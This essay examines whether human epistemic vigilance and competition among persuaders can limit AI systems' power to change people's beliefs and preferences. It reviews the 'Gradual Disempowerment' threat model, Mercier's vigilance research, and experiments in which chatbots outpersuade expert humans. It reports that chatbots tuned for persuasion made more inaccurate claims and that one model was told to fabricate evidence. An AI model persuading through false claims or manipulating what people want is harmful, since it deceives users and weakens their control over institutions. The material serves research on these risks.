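# Epistemic vigilance and competing persuaders as limits on AI's power to shape preferences

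## What is the worry about AI changing what people want, and what do sceptics reply?

Some researchers argue that AI systems could slowly change what large numbers of people want, and that elections and markets would then stop protecting people from bad governments and bad products. Sceptics reply that people are hard to persuade, pointing to what psychologists call epistemic vigilance, the mental mechanisms people use to evaluate what others tell them and decide whom to trust. They also argue that competing persuaders, such as rival parties or brands trying to move the same audience in different directions, limit one another's influence.

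### How votes and purchases correct institutions

Elections and markets are feedback systems. People live with the results of what a government or firm does, compare those results with what they want, and vote or buy accordingly. The government or firm gains or loses as a result, so it has a reason to change. People don't need expertise to take part. A bus passenger who knows nothing about timetabling still knows that she waited forty minutes in the rain, and if enough passengers buy cars, the bus company will notice.

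The loop works only if people's wants come mostly from somewhere other than the institution they are judging. If the institution can change those wants, it can satisfy people without improving its service. A bus company with angry passengers, for example, could run more buses, or it could persuade people that staying at home is a better way to live. Either would stop the complaints, and a satisfaction survey could not show which the company had done.

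Parents, neighbours, priests and advertisers have always influenced what people want, and people's feedback to institutions still works despite much of this influence. It fails when an institution can change the people who judge it more easily than it can change what it gives them. People have long disagreed about whether firms can already do this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) recounts that the economist John Kenneth Galbraith called advertising "the manipulation of consumer desire" in 1958. Robert Arrington replied in 1982 that advertising very seldom manipulates its audience, and Michael Phillips argued in 1997, from a large body of evidence, that the critics vastly overestimate its power. The dispute about AI is much the same, but concerns a more capable persuader.

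### The argument in "Gradual Disempowerment"

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) sets out the AI version of the worry. It starts from the observation that the economy, the state and culture currently serve human preferences fairly well, though nothing guarantees this. People control these systems explicitly, chiefly through voting and consumer choice. They also control them implicitly, because a state needs the cooperation of taxpayers, clerks and soldiers, and a firm needs workers, so neither can stray too far from what people will tolerate. The paper argues that both kinds of control weaken as AI replaces human labour and thought. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI will pursue those rewards more effectively than people did. Trouble in one system spreads to the others, and on this argument humanity eventually loses its influence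 over its own future permanently.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could change what people want by changing culture, which, they write in a footnote, "not only reflects human preferences but actively shapes them". Firms and states already shape culture to suit themselves, and one of the paper's examples is the tobacco industry. AI could do this more effectively by exploiting known biases in human judgment or, at the extreme, by manipulation strong enough to override that judgment. In *Position*, the version that the six researchers published at a machine learning conference in July 2025, they write that "cultural shifts alter economic and political behavior". A firm or state that can change culture can therefore influence the votes and purchases that would otherwise restrain it.

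The paper contrasts its scenario with the sudden takeovers that AI safety researchers more often discuss. Its argument doesn't require a jump in capability or an AI system with a secret plan, and every step could be a product that people are glad to have.

Jan Kulveit, the paper's lead author, later put the point about preferences more starkly in *Why You Don’t Believe in Xhosa Prophecies*. In 1856 a young Xhosa woman in southern Africa, Nongqawuse, had a vision: if her people killed their cattle and destroyed their grain, their ancestors would rise, bring better cattle and drive out the British. The Xhosa killed about 400,000 cattle, and within a year about 40,000 people had starved. Economic and political power are no help, Kulveit argues, to people whose preferences someone else can hijack: "If the Xhosa had voted, they would have voted to kill the cattle." The prophecy died out because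 it destroyed the people who believed it. Ideas that spread mainly among AI systems would face no such limit. (*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a reader's rough notes on the paper, counts a related point among its best: culture has so far had to keep humans economically productive, and so alive.)

When readers asked for concrete cases, Kulveit suggested that people might come to believe that AIs are humanity's rightful successors and hand over their resources, or might plug themselves into machines that produce pleasure and stop caring about anything else. One commenter, who lives in Belgium, said such cases count as gradual only if nobody overthrows the Belgian government and multi-party elections continue every four years. The commenter expected many people to spend their resources badly by their own standards, but saw this as a matter of degree and not a special crisis.

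Sahoo (2026) argues in *Memetic Capture* that people may not notice and object because cultural disempowerment is "self-concealing". Someone who loses a job knows it, but someone whose wants have shifted experiences only the new wants, and so may never feel the loss that prompts a boycott or a protest vote. This explains well why a change in preferences might go uncorrected, but it gives no reason to think that anybody can make the change. For that, Sahoo relies on the claim that recommendation algorithms have already radicalised politics and shifted elections, which is the kind of claim sceptics dispute.

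The Xhosa story is also an awkward example of hijacked preferences. In Kulveit's telling, the Xhosa wanted healthy cattle and an end to colonial rule both before and after the prophecy. Only their belief about how to achieve these goals changed.

### Belief, attitude, preference, persuasion and manipulation

Beliefs, attitudes and preferences are distinct. Suppose a shopper is choosing between two brands of toothpaste, one with fluoride and one without it that tastes nicer. She believes that fluoride prevents cavities, and that belief is true or false. If she rates the fluoride brand 80 out of 100 and the other 60, those ratings are her attitudes. Her preference is for the fluoride brand over the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines preference as a person's own comparative evaluation and distinguishes it from matters of fact. An attitude can change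 without changing a preference, so if her rating of the fluoride brand drops from 80 to 70, she still chooses it.

Preferences can change by two routes, and the arithmetic shows the difference. In a model by the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out, the value of an option X is an average over the ways things might turn out, with each outcome w weighted by its probability:

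U(X) = Σ P(w | X) · u(w)

P represents the person's beliefs, and u represents her basic evaluations, meaning how much she cares about each outcome. Suppose our shopper values a year without cavities at 10 and a year with cavities at 0. She thinks she has an 80% chance of a year without cavities with fluoride and a 50% chance without it, and the rival brand's nicer taste is worth 1 to her. The fluoride brand then scores 8 and the rival scores 5 + 1 = 6. If the rival's advertising convinces her that fluoride does nothing, the scores become 5 and 6, and she switches to the rival. She also switches if the advertising leaves her beliefs unchanged but makes her care more about taste, so that it is worth 4, because the scores are then 8 and 9.

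The till records the same sale either way, so the manufacturer gets the same feedback, but a false belief is easier to correct. A shopper who is wrong about fluoride may change her mind when she gets a dentist's bill, whereas one who has come to care more about taste has made no factual mistake for evidence to correct. The strongest form of the worry about AI concerns the second route, a change in u. The Xhosa prophecy was a disastrous case of the first.

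Some economists have doubted that the second route exists. George Stigler and Gary Becker argued in 1977 that changes in information, prices and income explain apparent changes of taste, such as fashions, addictions and the effects of marketing, while tastes themselves stay the same. The encyclopedia treats this as an open question, and notes that models which allow only beliefs to change are subject to rather strong constraints. If Stigler and Becker were right, keeping people's beliefs accurate would also protect their preferences.

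Persuasion and manipulation both describe what the advertiser does. Persuasion is changing someone's beliefs, attitudes or choices through communication, whether honest or not. A dentist who shows the shopper the results of a clinical trial persuades her, and so does a salesman who invents a trial. Manipulation is influence that works by misleading people or exploiting weaknesses in their judgment, so only the salesman manipulates her.

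Definitions in the AI literature are close to this but don't quite agree. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), treats manipulation as the part of persuasion that deliberately circumvents or degrades a person's capacity to reason. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes it as influence without the person's "full awareness or understanding", and says it is hard to separate from legitimate influence. Awareness is a doubtful test, because if the salesman hints that the shopper's breath is putting people off, she may see exactly what he is doing and still buy the minty brand. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out the same difficulty with guilt trips and nagging, which people call manipulation even though they are fairly obvious. Philosophers have variously defined manipulation as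 bypassing reason, as trickery and as pressure, but have not settled on one account.

These distinctions affect how to interpret experiments. Akbulut and colleagues ran nine studies with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India. Participants rated their view of a question in public policy, finance or health on a scale from 0 to 100. They then either discussed it with a large language model (the kind of AI system behind chatbots) or, in the control group, read information cards that also favoured one side. Afterwards they rated their view again and could commit to an action and put money behind it. The researchers call the rating a measure of belief, though on policy questions it is closer to a measure of attitude. They call the overall result "persuasive efficacy" rather than manipulation, because participants who changed their view may have responded to fair arguments,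 unfair ones or both. Choosing whether to give money is closer to expressing a preference, but a participant may give money because her beliefs have changed, even if what she cares about has not.

### The sceptical reply, premise by premise

The sceptics' case is easiest to examine as an argument in steps:

1. People resist messages that do not serve them.
2. Persuaders are many, and they push in different directions.
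3. So no persuader can steer people's preferences far.

If step 3 holds, votes and purchases go on carrying what people want, and the feedback argument loses the link it depends on.

Both premises were already used in an earlier, narrower debate over whether AI-generated disinformation threatens Western democracies. The case for the first premise ran roughly as follows. People tend to dismiss claims that clash with what they already believe, often too readily. They accept a claim on someone's word only if they think that person is knowledgeable and honest, and that reputation takes years to earn. Outside the laboratory, they choose what to read, and mostly choose what they agree with. When a message does change someone's mind, the effect tends to fade, and changing people's opinions on a point of fact seldom changes how they vote. The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier has assembled much of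 the evidence that people are less gullible than most of us suppose. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and elections*, which reviews the 2024 elections, gives similar reasons for thinking that alarm about AI was overblown: mass persuasion is difficult, the intended audience is hard to reach, and messages that AI tailors to individual voters have had limited effect.

Sceptics supported the second premise by pointing to competition for attention. A new source of propaganda, however fluent, has to win its audience from newspapers, broadcasters and online personalities, who gain by exposing its lies. Producing more text does not give people more hours to read it. Sceptics added that governments, large media companies and other established institutions would have better AI than the fringe groups attacking them. This is reassuring about fringe disinformation but less so about a dominant persuader,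 because the second premise depends on opponents of roughly comparable strength.

The argument made by sceptics of the disinformation scare does not easily extend to preferences. Disinformation consists of false claims, and vigilance is mainly a way of evaluating claims, but the shopper who came to care more about taste need not have heard any false ones. Competition among news media in Western democracies also implies little about countries where the state owns the broadcasters, or about a chatbot that someone consults alone. The sceptics were not trying to settle these questions, and their argument would need more support to do so.

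The two premises are also independent, and either one can limit persuasion when the other fails. Let s be the number of percentage points that one unrebutted message moves the average listener on a scale from 0 to 100, and let a and b be the numbers of messages from two opposed sides. As a crude approximation, the net effect of all the messages is s × (a − b). To use invented figures, a wary public with s = 0.01 that hears 100 messages from one side and none from the other moves by one point. The second premise fails in this case, so the small effect is due entirely to the first. A gullible public with s = 0.5 that hears 100 messages from one side and 98 from the other also moves by one point, because of the second premise alone. If the same gullible public heard nothing from the other side, both premises would fail and it would move by 50 points.

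If either people's vigilance or competition among persuaders is a strong enough safeguard, the sceptic doesn't need the other, so an opponent has to show that both can fail at once. This may be more likely than it would be if the two were independent. People often catch a lie because a rival of the liar has pointed it out, and a public with only one source would not have that help.

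## How do people judge what they are told?

The sceptics' first premise, that people resist messages that do not serve them, rests on the theory of epistemic vigilance. *Epistemic Vigilance* (Sperber, Clément et al., 2010) set out the theory but called several of its own assumptions "rather speculative". Hugo Mercier, one of the paper's seven authors, has since made the case more boldly in *How Gullible Are We?*, a 2017 review of the evidence, and in his 2020 book *Not Born Yesterday*. In *How Good Are We At Evaluating Communicated Information?* (2021), he wrote that vigilance makes people "largely immune to mass persuasion".

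### Why listening has to pay

The theory starts from an evolutionary argument, which Mercier traces to work on animal signals by the biologist Richard Dawkins and a colleague:

1. People gain a great deal from what others tell them, but a speaker's interests seldom match a listener's exactly, so speakers sometimes gain by misleading.
2. If listeners lost more from false messages than they gained from true ones, natural selection would favour people who stopped listening.
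3. Speakers without listeners would gain nothing by speaking, so communication would collapse.
4. Humans in fact communicate all the time. Listening must therefore have paid on average, and listeners must have had some way of rejecting enough of the harmful messages.

Suppose, with invented figures, that 70% of messages are true, and that a listener gains 1 point by believing a true message and loses 3 by believing a false one. If she believes everything, she averages 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2 points per message, so she would do better to ignore every message. If she rejects two thirds of the false messages and mistakenly rejects a tenth of the true ones, she averages 0.63 − 0.3 = 0.33. She still believes a third of the false messages, but she now gains from listening. Speakers also gain less from lying than they did when she believed everything, which gives them more reason to be honest.

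Communication can work between enemies and fail between relatives, depending on whether something keeps the signals honest. Mercier gave an example of each in a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation. Some gazelles jump on the spot when wild dogs approach. Only a fit gazelle can do this, so the dogs learn which animals they would fail to catch, and both sides avoid a futile chase. A foetus and its mother have far more in common, but the foetus has no honest way to signal how much food it needs. Each produces huge amounts of hormones to counter the other, and the food supply stays about the same.

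The argument concerns an average over the conditions in which humans evolved, when professional marketing did not exist. Mercier accepts this and answers with a comparison to diet. He says that cheap calories are now almost unlimited, yet even overweight people miss their calorie target by only about 10%. The comparison is less reassuring than he intends, because a small daily surplus is how people become overweight, and the worry about AI is also about small pushes in one direction that add up over years.

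### Checking the claim, the source and the argument

The most basic check is whether a claim fits what the listener already believes. She has to use background knowledge to understand a sentence, and Sperber and colleagues argue that she can test the claim against that same knowledge with almost no extra effort. If the two clash, her response depends on how much she trusts the speaker and how sure she is of her own view. If a drunk in the street says there is a white elephant around the corner, she ignores him. If a man she took to be in his early twenties says he is 29, she corrects herself. If a trusted friend tells her that Gil, whom she believes to be a doctor, is only 22, she has to give up either her confidence in the friend or her belief that Gil is a doctor.

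Psychologists have measured how strongly people favour their own views by asking them to estimate something like the length of the Nile, then showing them the estimate of someone equally well informed and letting them revise their own. Moving halfway towards the other estimate would be sensible, but on average people move only about a third of the way. Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Vigilant conservatism in evaluating communicated information*, tested one explanation, that people overrate their own estimates because they can recall their own reasons and not the other person's. If so, giving participants less time should have weakened the bias, but it did not. The researchers suggest instead that people discount advice because advisers' interests rarely coincide with theirs. This would make sense as a general habit, but advisers have little to gain by lying about the length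 of a river, and discounting their estimates made the participants' own less accurate than they could have been.

A listener can also check the source. A reliable informant must know the truth (competence) and be willing to share it (benevolence). Sperber and colleagues review experiments showing that children look for both from an early age. Fabrice Clément and others found that three-year-olds prefer informants who have been right before. Olivier Mascaro and Dan Sperber found that children of the same age prefer benevolent informants, and consider both what they have seen and what they have heard about an informant's character. By four, children can predict that a dishonest informant will say something false, even though dishonest informants usually present themselves as kind and capable.

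Adults often use shortcuts, such as judging people by their faces. Janine Willis and Alexander Todorov showed participants photographs of faces for a tenth of a second, and the participants' ratings of trustworthiness correlated at 0.73 with ratings that others made with no time limit. People therefore form such impressions almost at once, but the study doesn't show that the impressions are right. Experience seems to help more, and people who trust nobody miss some of it because they seldom find out when they were wrong. Harkness (2020), reviewing Mercier's book, describes experiments in which the social scientist Toshio Yamagishi found that the most trusting participants were also the best at working out whom to trust.

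A good argument can persuade people to accept a claim that seems implausible and comes from a source they have no special reason to trust. Researchers have tested this with puzzles that most people get wrong. In one, Anna is looking at Ben, and Ben is looking at Clara. Anna is married and Clara is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried person? Most people answer that they can't tell without knowing whether Ben is married. But the answer is yes either way, because if Ben is married, he is looking at Clara, who is unmarried, and if he isn't, Anna, who is married, is looking at him. Mercier reports that people given such puzzles start out very confident in the wrong answer and change their minds quite easily once someone explains the right one.

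The result may not carry over to political questions, because most of them lack the provable answers that puzzles have. Mercier and Sperber explain the result with a wider theory, which holds that people reason mainly to convince others and to evaluate others' arguments. People therefore look for reasons that support their own side, but examine an opponent's reasons with some care. This works well in a group whose members disagree and want the right answer. In a group that already agrees, nobody looks for flaws, and members tend to become more extreme. Vigilance about arguments thus depends partly on hearing from someone who disagrees.

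### Why Mercier rejects the arms race

Mercier now calls these mechanisms "open vigilance" rather than "epistemic vigilance". He wants to stress that their main function is to let people accept more information from others, even strangers, because they can check what they are told.

Mercier objects to the common picture of an arms race, in which liars became better at lying and listeners better at catching them. That race would have started with gullible ancestors who slowly became sceptical. But chimpanzees, our close relatives, generally ignore a human who points to help them find something, whereas humans rely on communication for almost everything they do. If our common ancestor was more like a chimpanzee in this respect, humans have become more open over time. Reason's *People Are Less Gullible Than You Think* also points out that an arms race tends to leave the balance between the two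 sides unchanged, which does not fit the enormous growth of human communication.

The two accounts differ on what happens when people are too tired or distracted to think. If scepticism is a late addition to a gullible mind, exhausted people should become gullible again. Mercier instead expects people who cannot evaluate a message to ignore it and keep the views they have. He points to the Korean War, when captors starved, beat and exhausted prisoners and made them read Mao for hours, but won almost no real converts. He also dismisses the famous story that cinemas sold more Coca-Cola by flashing its name on screen too briefly for anyone to notice, because the man behind the claim made it up.

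When 80,000 Hours asked Mercier what would happen if nobody could tell real videos from fakes and no trusted newspaper were left to check them, he agreed that people would mostly stop changing their minds. They would then make worse choices about how to vote and what to buy. A voter who ignores every report of corruption is hard to manipulate, but she also won't vote out a government because of those reports, even when they are true.

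### What a source's word is worth

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows why judging the source matters so much. Suppose a shopper thinks there is a 10% chance that a new toothpaste repairs tooth enamel. Her dentist, who has no stake in the matter, tells her that it does. Say the dentist would make this claim with 90% probability if it were true and with 10% probability if it were false, so that she is nine times likelier to make it if it is true. The shopper's new estimate should be

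P(true | dentist's claim) = (0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 0.5

or 50%. Now suppose she hears the same claim from an actor in an advertisement, whom the manufacturer pays to make it whether or not it is true. Both conditional probabilities are 1, and the estimate becomes

P(true | actor's claim) = (0.1 × 1) / (0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 1) = 0.1

which is where she began. She doesn't have to catch the actor in a lie or know anything about enamel. She needs to know only that he would have said the same thing either way. This is a powerful defence, and it doesn't weaken as the actor's script improves.

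But suppose the manufacturer is secretly paying the dentist. The claim is then no evidence at all, so the shopper's estimate should stay at 10%, but she still raises it to 50%. Her arithmetic is as good as before, but she has put the wrong numbers into it because she misjudged the source. Mercier himself once gave twenty euros to a stranger who said he was a hospital doctor with a lost wallet. Traditions of Conflict's *Book Review*, a critical essay on *Not Born Yesterday*, quotes his explanation that once you accept that someone is who he says he is, "a number of actions follow logically".

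Reputation is meant to prevent this kind of error, and in a village it often does, since people who know Lisa can compare notes about whether she is honest. It works less well among millions of people, where Sperber and colleagues call vigilance "short-sighted". They point out that people often accept a large-scale reputation simply because others accept it, and that gurus and religious leaders can end up more trusted than anyone whose reliability their followers have checked. When such a leader says something that makes no sense, followers may decide that they have not fully understood it. People also count the same testimony several times, because they fail to notice that the many people repeating it all got it from one source. Mercier calls this a consistent weakness in human judgment.

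A persuader can also mislead while saying only true things. Suppose researchers run ten trials of the toothpaste, and each trial has a two in three chance of being favourable if the toothpaste works and a one in three chance if it doesn't. Each favourable trial then doubles the odds that it works, and each unfavourable trial halves them. Five trials are favourable and five are unfavourable, so anyone who sees all ten should still think there is a 10% chance that the toothpaste works. The manufacturer publishes only the five favourable ones. A shopper who assumes there were no others doubles her odds five times, from 1:9 to 32:9, and becomes 78% sure that it works.

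A manufacturer can mislead a reader by publishing only five favourable trials, even if it reports each one accurately. To protect herself, she has to think about the trials she did not see, and realise that the manufacturer could have found five good ones to publish whether or not the product works. Mercier concedes that this kind of selective reporting works. He says writers of clever political books are already very good at it, and he expects large language models to make it easier.

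### Beliefs that cost the believer nothing

Mercier explains why so many people believe in conspiracies despite being this careful by distinguishing intuitive from reflective beliefs. Intuitive beliefs come from perception or simple testimony, and people act on them. If his wife tells him she is at home tonight, he behaves as if he had seen her there. People can hold reflective beliefs just as confidently, but these have little connection to what they do. An employee who has seen her boss shredding documents is frightened and keeps quiet, whereas someone who believes that the CIA organised the attacks of 11 September 2001 will say so in public, apparently without fearing that the agency will retaliate. Mercier argues that most popular false beliefs are reflective and can benefit the people who hold them, for example by winning them friends among fellow believers.

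The Xhosa who killed their cattle do not fit this account well, because their belief drastically changed their behaviour. Mercier explains harmful mistakes differently, arguing that people were already inclined to make them. He applies this to bloodletting, which about a third of the world's cultures have practised, most without ever hearing of the ancient Greek and Roman physicians whose theories supposedly justified it. He concludes that the theories followed the practice. He may well be right, but Traditions of Conflict argues that if people readily accept what fits their existing views, a deceiver can choose lies that fit, much as the prophecy fitted what the Xhosa already wanted.

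The economist Bryan Caplan argues that voters can hold foolish beliefs about policy with little consequence to themselves, because one vote almost never decides an election. Mercier broadly agrees, and says people are less vigilant about beliefs that make no difference to them. In voters' defence, he says that public opinion about the economy has usually followed economic conditions closely, and that voters tend to know where a candidate stands on the issue they care about most. But he accepts that unfounded fear of nuclear power contributed to reactor closures in countries such as Germany, and that burning coal instead killed thousands of people.

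On this theory, vigilance should protect people better when they buy things than when they vote. A driver who believes a false claim about a car pays for the repairs herself, but a voter shares the cost of a false belief about energy policy with millions of others.

### Do people believe first and check afterwards?

In the early 1990s, Daniel Gilbert and his colleagues argued that vigilance comes after acceptance, because people accept a statement in the act of understanding it and need a separate effort to reject it. They told participants that they would be learning words of Hopi, a Native American language, and showed them sentences such as "A Monishna is a star", each followed by the word TRUE or FALSE. On some trials, they distracted participants while this word appeared. Later, participants tended to remember the false statements from those trials as true, but much less often remembered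 the true ones as false.

Sperber and colleagues reply that nothing follows from learning that a Monishna is not a star, so participants had no reason to make the effort. They cite a similar 2005 experiment by Uri Hasson and others that used statements that would matter if false. Being told that "Patrick is a good father" is false, for instance, suggests a good deal about Patrick. Participants did not automatically accept statements like these.

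Porot and Mandelbaum defend Gilbert in *Belief*. They point to his 1993 study, in which participants read a crime report containing details the researchers had labelled as false. Distracted participants recommended longer prison sentences when the false details were incriminating and shorter ones when they were exculpatory, so they had used information they knew, or should have known, was wrong. Other critics suggest that distracted people guess, and tend to guess "true". Porot and Mandelbaum reply that these critics rely on experiments without comparable distraction, and that guessing "true" almost blindly would hardly be better than being gullible.

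Neither side has shown that people are generally gullible or generally careful. Porot and Mandelbaum accept that people can reject implausible claims and dubious sources, but think they do so mainly when they expect an attack on beliefs they care about. If so, people would be most open to messages that arrive while they are distracted and feel no threat. The experiment by Trouche and colleagues is some evidence against this, since time pressure did not make people more likely to take advice. But the experiment hurried people instead of distracting them, and estimating a river's length is a different task from reading a police report.

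Timothy Levine, who studies deception, also believes that trust comes first. His truth-default theory holds that people normally assume honesty without considering the alternative, until something makes them suspicious, such as an obvious motive to lie or a warning from someone else. This assumption is reasonable because people are poor at detecting lies from a speaker's manner. In 2006, Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo combined the results of many experiments and found that people correctly identified 61% of truths and 47% of lies. If nine statements in ten are honest, someone with those abilities would be right about 60% of the time (0.9 × 61 + 0.1 × 47), while someone who believed everything would be right 90% of the time. When Hee Sun Park, Levine and colleagues asked students how they had discovered a lie, most said they had learned of it later, from other people or from physical evidence.

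Sperber and colleagues agree that lies are hard to spot from behaviour, even for trained observers and even when the liars are three years old. They think people do better by considering what a speaker knows and wants. They also question whether anyone could notice a reason for suspicion without already being on the lookout, and they compare listening to walking down a crowded street, where people are relaxed but still watch those around them. In practice this is close to Levine's view, since on both accounts people become wary when they see a motive to deceive and may not become wary when the motive is well hidden.

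The effect of repetition is harder for vigilance theorists to explain. In 1977 Lynn Hasher and her colleagues found that people rate statements they have seen before as more likely to be true. Porot and Mandelbaum describe later studies that found the same effect for claims participants knew to be false, for fake news headlines, and even for the sentence "The Earth is a perfect square". They report that in one of these studies, a single earlier exposure to headlines flagged as false roughly doubled the number of "true" responses. They also cite evidence that a fact-check works better after a false headline than alongside it, which fits their view that rejecting a claim takes attention.

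People may rate a claim higher without believing it, for example if they once thought it absurd and now think it merely very unlikely. Vigilance theorists can also repeat their answer to Gilbert, that people have little reason to be careful about trivia, but this works less well for political headlines. Trouche and colleagues, including Mercier, also found signs of the same effect in their own experiments, where participants gave more weight to opinions they had seen repeatedly. Repetition requires neither a trusted source nor a good argument, so it favours whoever can reach people most often.

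### Tastes and habits are not claims

All these checks apply to claims, which can be true or false. An advertisement that shows attractive people laughing as they drink a certain cola gives the viewer nothing to compare with her background knowledge and no argument to evaluate. In Jeffrey's model of preference, vigilance protects P, her estimates of how likely things are, but does not directly protect u, how much she cares about them.

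Mercier says something similar about gambling. His interviewer at 80,000 Hours suggested that the designers of gambling machines had found a bug in the human brain and were exploiting it. Mercier agreed that this was manipulation, but of different mechanisms from those in his book, because "no one has to talk you into going to the casino". This is a fair defence of his theory, but it means that the theory offers no assurance about products that people come to want by using them.

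Mercier treats advertising in much the same way. *The evolution of trust*, a strategy+business review of his book, jokes that he would consider all advertising spending wasted, but the book is more careful. In a passage quoted by Traditions of Conflict, Mercier writes that an appealing advertisement can shift shoppers between nearly identical brands of soda or toothpaste, and make the company a lot of money, without "any genuine persuasion having taken place". He thinks this is harmless because the shopper loses nothing by switching. He may be right about toothpaste, but his reasoning doesn't show that advertising is harmless when the options differ and the shopper's own tastes decide which is better for her.

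Vigilance about claims may also give preferences some protection, because people can distrust a person as well as a claim. A shopper who thinks a salesman is out for himself may resist his enthusiasm as well as his facts. But people can also acquire a new taste first and adopt the beliefs that go with it later. Mercier notes that, according to sociologists of religion, converts usually join a group because they like the company and the activities, and accept its doctrines only later. He offers this as evidence that preachers do not simply talk people into their beliefs. It also means that a group can change people's beliefs by first giving them something they want to keep.

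## Does vigilance hold against conversational AI?

The propaganda and advertising campaigns that Mercier counts as failures mostly sent everyone the same message. A chatbot can respond to the particular reason a person gives, and it can call up more evidence than any human persuader could remember. In large experiments where chatbots argued with volunteers, a single conversation of about ten minutes often moved people by about ten points on a scale from 0 to 100. These results challenge the sceptics' view. Most of the experiments measured attitudes or beliefs, and one measured what people did with a small sum of money. None could separate a change in what people care about from a change in what they think is true.

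### What makes a chatbot persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) is the largest of these studies, with 76,977 adults in Britain. Each participant rated their agreement with a political statement, discussed it by text with one of 19 large language models, and then rated it again. The statements came from a politically balanced set of 707, and the researchers told the model which side to argue. A control group had no persuasive conversation. Participants could leave after two exchanges without losing their fee, but the average conversation lasted seven exchanges and nine minutes. The average effect across conditions was 9.4 percentage points. GPT-4o moved people's views 41% further in conversation than with a 200-word written message.

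Larger models were more persuasive, but training with ten times as much computing power added only about 1.6 points. Tailoring messages to each voter's personal data added 0.4 points on average. Much of the public worry about AI persuasion had concerned these two factors. Post-training, the further training that shapes a model's behaviour after it has learned from a large body of text, could make more difference. Two versions of GPT-4o, apparently equal in size, differed by 3.5 points. The researchers also trained a separate model to predict which of a dozen possible replies would be most persuasive, and the chatbot sent that reply. This raised a small, freely available model from about 6 points to about 9, level with one of the versions of GPT-4o, so people with modest budgets can build a persuasive chatbot.

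The researchers also tested eight sets of instructions. Some used well-known techniques, such as storytelling, appeals to the listener's own moral values, and deep canvassing, in which a canvasser asks sympathetic questions and swaps personal experiences. The most effective instruction was to give plenty of facts and evidence, which moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a bare instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Moral appeals and deep canvassing did worse than the bare instruction. The number of checkable claims a chatbot made was the best predictor of how persuasive it would be, and each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points of extra persuasion.

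Greater persuasiveness came with lower accuracy. Overall, 81% of the chatbots' claims were rated accurate in fact-checking, but when the researchers told the more persuasive version of GPT-4o to concentrate on facts, its share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. They estimated that a chatbot with every feature that increased persuasion would move people by 15.9 points, or by 26.5 points if they disagreed at the outset. In the conditions closest to that combination, about 30% of the claims were inaccurate.

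The errors do not seem to have caused the persuasion. When the researchers told one model to make up evidence, it produced slightly more false claims and persuaded people no better. Perhaps the errors arise because a model that has to keep producing factual claims runs out of accurate ones. Participants did not penalize the errors, though.

### Chatbots against expert persuaders

The 2025 experiments had no human persuaders, so they could not show whether a person could also have moved paid volunteers by ten points in nine minutes. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared human and AI persuaders in 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three of its four experiments, participants discussed one of ten British policy questions with either a human or a leading AI model, without being told which. The control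 group chatted with ChatGPT about something unrelated to politics. The AI models followed the instructions that had worked best in 2025, which were to use many facts.

The researchers gave the humans considerable help. They offered prizes of up to £1,000, let a group of elite debaters choose the policy questions, and paid the debaters to research them beforehand. Four of the debaters were world champions, and the professional canvassers had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. The table shows how far each group moved people compared with the control group.

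| Persuaders | Number | Preparation | Average effect (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen laypeople | 132 | None | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | Questions a week in advance | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | About 13 practice conversations | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | A further 8 hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 |

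The AI models moved people by about 13 points. The most persuasive of the 275 humans in the first two experiments had an estimated effect of 9.9 points. Among participants who initially opposed the position put to them, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to humans, depending on the group.

Coaching did little to make the debaters more persuasive. They could practise against the AI that had beaten them, see how far each of their own past conversations had moved the other person, and read what the AI would have written in their place. Afterwards they wrote longer messages and made 54% more checkable claims, but their one-point gain in persuasiveness could easily have been due to chance.

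Limiting the AI's speed and length worked much better. It normally wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, whereas the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero, and its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across the 13 groups of human and AI persuaders in the first two experiments, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. That figure compares group averages, which typically correlate more strongly than individual results do. Still, the AI seems to have won by saying more, not through any special insight into the people it was talking to.

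The fourth experiment measured donations to charity. Earlier work by some of the same researchers had found that a chatbot can change people's opinions without changing their actions, and that conversations full of information were less effective at getting people to take political action. For this experiment, the researchers recruited 18 canvassers from a firm that had spent seven years raising money for Save the Children. After talking with a canvasser or an AI model, participants could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

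A donation is better evidence of a preference than a rating is, but the researchers had told the AI to explain what a donation achieves in practice, so participants may have changed only their beliefs about how much good 50 pence would do. The sum was also small, and participants had only just received it from the experimenters.

### Can people tell when a chatbot is wrong?

After each conversation about policy, Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants whether their partner had lied or made things up, then compared the answers with the share of the partner's claims that an automated fact-check had rated inaccurate. The correlation was 0.05, which means accuracy explained about 0.25% of the variation in suspicion. Participants' sense of having learned a lot was as strongly associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones.

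This is a poor result for vigilance, though it fits Levine's finding that people usually discover lies only later. A participant who reads an unfamiliar housing statistic mid-conversation has nothing to compare it with. Background knowledge seems to give some protection, since the AI's lead over human persuaders was somewhat smaller among participants who already knew more about the issue.

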